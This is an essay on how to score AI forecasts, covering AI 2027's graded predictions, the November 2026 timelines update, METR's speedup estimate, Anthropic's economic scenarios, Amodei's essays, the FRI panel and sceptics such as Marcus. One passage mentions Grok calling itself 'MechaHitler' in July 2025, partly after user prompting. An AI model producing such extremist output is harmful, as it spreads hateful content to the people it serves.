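Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own scenario in February 2026 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. The table gives some of their results and adds three claims about 2026. SWE-bench Verified tests the ability to fix real software bugs.

| Claim in the scenario | What happened |
|---|---|
| AI scores 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | The best score was 74.5% |
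| The leading company is worth $500 billion in June 2025 | OpenAI was, in October 2025 |
| Its yearly revenue rate reaches $18 billion in 2025 | OpenAI's reached about $20 billion |
| It is 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals in late 2025 | The lead was 0 to 2 months |
| The Pentagon starts contracting with it directly in late 2026 | The Pentagon signed a $200 million contract with Anthropic in July 2025 |
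| It is worth $2.5 trillion by the end of 2026 | Anthropic was worth about $2.2 trillion on 4 December 2026 |
| The stock market rises 30% in 2026 | The Nasdaq Composite was up about 4% on 4 December |

The Anthropic figure combines the Associated Press's estimate of $1.75 trillion after the first day of trading in November with Fortune's report of how far the shares had risen since. The Nasdaq figure uses the closing level Xinhua reported. Kokotajlo and colleagues didn't say which index they meant by "the stock market", but the Nasdaq is full of technology companies, so it's a generous choice.

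The looser claims are harder to grade. Lifland and Kokotajlo marked several descriptions of AI agents as "broadly accurate" or "fairly accurate", and admitted that one prediction was easy because it was already true when they published it. The scenario also predicted no AI incidents in late 2025 as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, excluding incidents that users provoked. In July 2025, Grok had called itself "MechaHitler", partly because of what users had typed, and Lifland and Kokotajlo couldn't decide how much that incident counted.

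### A speed instead of a score

Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated, for each number, how fast reality was moving compared with the story, then averaged the results instead of counting hits and misses. The score on SWE-bench Verified, for instance, rose by 2.5 points instead of the predicted 13, or about a fifth as much. Their overall figure was about 65% of the predicted pace, and in July 2026 they provisionally raised it to about 75%.

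The average depends on the weights. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged within categories first because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, and they didn't want those to dominate. The mean over the individual predictions was 75% and the median 84%. A critic quoted on the blog Second Thoughts objected that the 65% mostly reflected things like benchmark scores and data centre construction. The critic put progress in AI's speedup of the companies' own software research, which drives the whole plot, at only 17% of the prediction.

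Comparing the actual pace of events with the predicted pace helps to revise a forecast. AI 2027 has AI going from full automation of coding to superintelligence during 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the predicted pace, this would happen 32 to 51 months after publication, between late 2027 and mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated mid-2028 to mid-2030.

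But measuring pace can't easily show that a scenario was wrong, because any delay only lowers the multiplier. This is a numerical version of the "off-on-timing" defence. Lifland and Kokotajlo say that graders should check whether events are heading in a different direction entirely, but don't say how to recognise this. They could fix the problem by naming a pace that would count as failure, such as anything below 50% at the end of 2027.

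Outside graders have had similar trouble. In *AI 2027 tracker one year of predictions vs reality* (2026), a consultant in Hamburg sorted 53 of the scenario's claims into six groups. The success rate is 51% if it includes all 27 claims rated "confirmed", "ahead" or "on track", but 26% if it includes only the 14 rated "confirmed". No group is called "wrong". The closest is "behind", but a claim that AI would score 85% by mid-2025 is false if the best score was 74.5%.

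The tracker found that most claims about what AI could do were running late, but several about security were early. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that its Mythos model had found thousands of unknown software flaws, an ability that emerged from general training in code and reasoning. The scenario did not predict anything comparable until early 2027.

FutureSearch, a forecasting company, had been more conservative than the AI 2027 scenario's writers from the start. In its *AI 2027 Update* (2026), it acknowledges that a story's accuracy is hard to evaluate because nobody can measure how many details were right. One of its comparisons illustrates the problem. In the scenario, the Pentagon's contract leads OpenBrain to sideline or fire employees who sympathise with AI safety. FutureSearch matches this with the Pentagon's decision in February 2026 to label Anthropic a supply chain risk after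 the company refused some of its demands. The politics are similar, but one is about staff losing their jobs and the other is about a whole company losing government work, and a reader who accepts matches this loose will find many others.

FutureSearch's own forecast is easier to score. Its median date for an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, but much faster and more cheaply, moved from 2032 to 2031.

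### The update of November 2026

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) made two much bolder forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They said a "superhuman AI researcher" would likely arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown, and gave a "35-65% chance" that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

Their main evidence was a METR report on Anthropic. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, METR investigated for 11 weeks and estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, measured on an index of benchmarks (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the extra speed by October 2026. So AI alone would make progress 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7 times as fast, the figure Lifland and colleagues use.

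The same calculation gives 1.4 and 2.4 at the ends of METR's interval. The 80% is a guess, as METR stressed. METR also thinks faster growth in computing power can't explain the acceleration, but it removed the evidence from the public version, so outsiders can't fully check the most important input to the forecast.

Lifland and colleagues openly acknowledged that this result fitted their earlier work badly. Less than three months before, even their most aggressive model had given a probability below 4% to a speed-up of 1.7 by November 2026. To their credit, they stated the forecast precisely enough for anyone to calculate that, if METR is right, its log score is worse than −3.2.

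Several people signed the update, and they keep separate forecasts, so the 35–65% is best read as a spread of views, not one probability. If the event happens, someone who said 65% gets a Brier score of 0.25 and someone who said 35% gets 0.85. If it doesn't, the scores swap. Someone in the group will always have done fairly well if it is judged by its whole range, so readers should look for the individual numbers. Kokotajlo put the chance of such an AI by the end of 2027 at 23% in August, according to a reader's comment on the AI Futures Project blog.

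When forecasters revise a prediction often, every version should count toward their score. Kokotajlo's median date for full automation of coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026), and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) changed little. Scorers can grade each forecast for the months in which it stood. If they grade only the last one, forecasters can be wrong for years and still score well by revising their forecast the week before the deadline.

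The phrase "superhuman AI researcher" also needs a definition that can be checked. It means roughly the point at which a company would rather fire all its human researchers than give up its AIs and keep the best humans. No company will ever face that choice, so nobody will be able to observe the answer. Forecasters could instead ask a question that can be settled, such as whether METR, or another evaluator with access to a company's internal data, will estimate that AI alone was making progress there at least five times as fast as the historical rate by the end of 2027. Five is an arbitrary threshold, but it is far above 1.7. The forecasters would also have to define a "substantial deliberate slowdown". For example, they might cancel the question if the whole industry paused for three months, but not if one company delayed its work by a few weeks.

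Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI, disagreed with the update. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 under 50%, "but not so far under 50%". The two forecasts are closer than they sound. If "likely" means 60% and Mowshowitz means 40%, the outcome at the end of 2027 should move an undecided reader only from 50% to 60% confidence in one of them.

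### Three economies without odds

The Anthropic Institute's September 2026 working paper, *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, has the opposite problem of giving exact numbers without probabilities. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) modeled the US economy up to 2030 under three sets of assumptions about AI. They write that the scenarios "are not predictions, and we attach no probabilities to them".

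| Path | GDP in 2030 compared with an economy without AI | Approximate growth from 2026 to 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Modest | 1.6% higher | 10% |
| Substantial | 8.3% higher | 17% |
| Extreme | 32% higher | 43% |

Nobody will observe the economy without AI, so the middle column can't be scored. The right-hand column roughly converts it to total growth, assuming that the economy would otherwise grow by 2% a year and that AI had contributed almost nothing before 2026. A forecaster could use these figures to divide growth in real US GDP between 2026 and 2030 into four outcomes: under 5%, 5 to 13%, 13 to 30%, and over 30%. The lowest range covers a slump, which none of the three paths includes because Korinek and colleagues leave out recessions and catastrophes. Readers can work out which path they believe in by assigning a probability to each outcome.

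The results for jobs are easier to check because the US government publishes unemployment rates by occupation. On the extreme path, nearly one in five workers in office, sales, professional and management jobs is unemployed by 2030. The question could be whether the rate for these jobs will be above 10% in December 2030.

People won't learn much by 2027 about which path AI is following, because in the model almost all the differences between the paths appear later. Korinek and colleagues point out that the small effects on jobs so far fit both a modest path and the very beginning of an extreme one. Weak statistics in 2027 would therefore be little evidence against the extreme path.

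They also asked 10,980 American adults what they expected of AI and put the median answers into the model, which gave a result close to the substantial path. This doesn't make that path the most likely one, because the median answers to separate questions may not describe a future that any single person expects, and the model would have produced an equally precise GDP figure if every answer had been wrong.

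The scenarios make one claim that could be proved wrong. On the extreme path, workers' share of national income falls from 60% to 45% as growth rises sharply. If AI did almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and growth stayed at 4%, the model would be wrong, whatever odds anyone had given that path.

### Amodei's two essays

Dario Amodei of Anthropic has written about the benefits of AI in *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) and about its dangers in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). Together the essays could fit almost any dramatic future, but each contains some of the more specific claims that the head of an AI company has made.

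Both depend on "powerful AI", which Amodei defines as, among other things, smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. In 2024 he wrote that it could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer, and in 2026 that it could be one or two years away but might be considerably further off. These statements allow for both early and late arrival, so no arrival date would contradict them. The definition is also hard to apply. Mathematicians could check one of his examples, proving unsolved theorems, but there is no agreed way to judge another, writing extremely good novels.

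The most ambitious claim in the first essay is conditional on powerful AI arriving. Amodei predicts that within 5 to 10 years of that point, biology and medicine will make progress that would otherwise have taken 50 to 100 years. He thinks cancer deaths could fall by 95% or more. Cancer death rates have been falling by about 2% a year, which would cut them by only 18% in a decade. To fall by 95% in ten years, they would have to drop by 26% every year.

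This would be an excellent forecast to score if its time limit had a start date. Amodei could set that date by naming a system he considers powerful AI on the day it appears. Scorers could then check whether the US age-adjusted cancer death rate was at least 50% lower ten years later. That threshold is more lenient than 95% but still far beyond the old trend. If the rate fell by less than 50%, he could reasonably say that he had called a 95% fall possible, not certain. He could prevent that argument by giving a probability for each threshold.

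In the second essay he repeats a warning from 2025 that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. The warning gives a size and a deadline, 2030, but "could" leaves out the probability, and official statistics have no category for entry-level jobs. A workable substitute question is whether the number of Americans aged 20 to 24 in management, professional, sales and office work will fall by more than half between 2025 and 2030. It's imperfect because a displaced graduate might find another office job, but few people who took the warning seriously would expect young people's office employment to be normal in 2030.

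The rest of the second essay is mostly warning. Amodei thinks humanity can overcome the risks if it acts carefully and decisively. Like Hawking's "unless we learn how to avoid the risks", this is hard to contradict, but it still works as advice, which doesn't need to be scored.

### What "2050" means

Amodei's one or two years looks very different from the median dates for AGI that the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave in results published in June 2026, which were 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. The institute defines AGI as a commercial AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour.

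The institute asked two questions. The first was how likely it is that more than half of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the median answer in both groups was 80%. The second was when this will happen if it does, and the experts' median answer was 2050. Because the 2050 median is conditional on this happening, it does not mean a 50% chance by 2050. The table below combines the two answers and is approximate because it multiplies medians.

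| By the end of | If AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

The overall chance reaches 50% only in the late 2050s. The event is a vote by the panel, so a forecaster has to predict how its members will vote as well as what AI will do.

Readers can learn something from this forecast before 2050. If the experts' 20% chance of AGI by 2039 is spread evenly over the years, the chance by the end of 2027 is about 2%. The middle of the AI Futures Project's range for a similar system by then is 50%. Someone who trusts both equally now should be 96% confident in the Project if such a system arrives in time, and 66% confident in the panel if it doesn't. The panel answered in April and May, before METR's report, and some of its members may have changed their minds since. Forecasters in the institute's 2022 tournament underestimated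 AI progress.

A much nearer test, which both groups have forecast, is the length of software task that AI can complete with 80% reliability at the end of 2026, as measured by METR. The panel's median expert said 3.4 hours. According to the AI Futures Project, a central version of its 2025 model running at the scenario's speed gives about three working weeks, or 120 hours. In proportional terms, 20 hours is about halfway between the two, so a result above that favours the faster forecast and one below it favours the panel. METR may struggle to measure tasks of several weeks, so the two sides should agree now on what to do if it publishes only a lower bound.

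The institute also asked what effect AI will have on the United States over the next 20 years, and 57.5% of experts, 69.8% of superforecasters and 42% of the public expected a "somewhat or very positive" one. These figures are shares of people, not probabilities, and no statistic in 2046 will show whether the effect was somewhat positive.

### Sceptics who are as hard to pin down

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, wrote one of the main attacks on AI 2027. In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, he called it fiction and argued that it "almost certainly" underestimates how much time people have to prepare for general intelligence, "by years if not decades". This is also a forecast, and it covers everything from about 2029 to the middle of the century or later. The phrase "if not" leaves unclear whether Marcus expects a delay of decades or only thinks it possible.

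Marcus also wrote, in the spring of 2025, that there was only a small chance of "reliable AI agents that truly advance AI research" by the end of that year. He was probably right, since Lifland and Kokotajlo conceded that AI was helping with coding but much less with other parts of AI research. But the words "reliable" and "truly" would have made his forecast hard to refute whatever happened. By October 2026 METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the extra speed at Anthropic, and a sceptic could still answer that the agents make mistakes, so they aren't reliable.

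Marcus supposes that the scenario needs eight things to happen on time, gives each a generous 5% chance, and multiplies them to get an overall probability of about 4 in 100 billion. Multiplying is right only if the steps are independent, which Marcus says he assumes for simplicity. But the early steps make the later ones much more likely, because the scenario is about AI that speeds up AI research. If the first step has a 5% chance and each of the other seven has a 50% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the total is about 1 in 2,600, which is ten million times higher. More importantly, even if this one detailed scenario has a tiny probability, we still wouldn't know how likely people are to lose control of AI in some other way.

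A fair rewrite of Marcus's claim is that before March 2029, no AI will be able to do every coding task that the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, and do it faster and more cheaply. That date is two years after the one in the scenario. If "almost certainly" means 95%, he would score 0.005 if he is right and 1.8 if he is wrong. FutureSearch, with a median of 2031, would also think he is probably right, but with less confidence.

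*My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025), by a sceptical programmer, contains some forecasts that are easier to score than others. The programmer predicts that AI will not be able to make a 2025-quality video game in a single month by July 2027, and that AI will not outperform most coders by the end of that year. A panel of game reviewers could settle the first. The programmer also predicts that language models will still be "very stupid" and make mistakes that a five-year-old wouldn't. Somebody will always find such a mistake, so this forecast can hardly fail. It would be easier to score if it predicted how many of 1,000 problems, chosen in advance and easy for children, the best model will get wrong.

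The AI 2027 writer who replied to this post agreed with most of its predictions in the median case, so if those come true, we will learn little about which of the two writers understood AI better. The predictions useful for comparing them are the few that the AI 2027 writer thought less than 50% likely, such as the claim that AI still can't tell a funny new joke.

### Questions to ask of any claim

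1. Could a stranger settle it from published records? Nobody can look up whether a company would rather fire its researchers, but anyone can look up METR's time horizons.
2. Does the number belong to one person? In the November update, 35–65% can't be scored until each forecaster says which part of it is theirs.
3. What has to happen first? The panel's median of 2050 applies only if AGI arrives this century.
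4. When does the clock start? Amodei's decade of medical progress begins with powerful AI, and he hasn't said which system will count.
5. What result would the writer call wrong, and not just late? Lifland and Kokotajlo can turn any delay into a slower pace.
6. When will the evidence start to differ? For Anthropic's three economies it is after 2027, so a verdict before then is premature.
7. Who gives a clearly different number for the same event? The panel's 3.4 hours and the scenario's three weeks are about the same tasks on the same date.
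8. Would the critic's own claim pass these tests? Marcus's "years if not decades" needs a date as much as AI 2027 needs odds.
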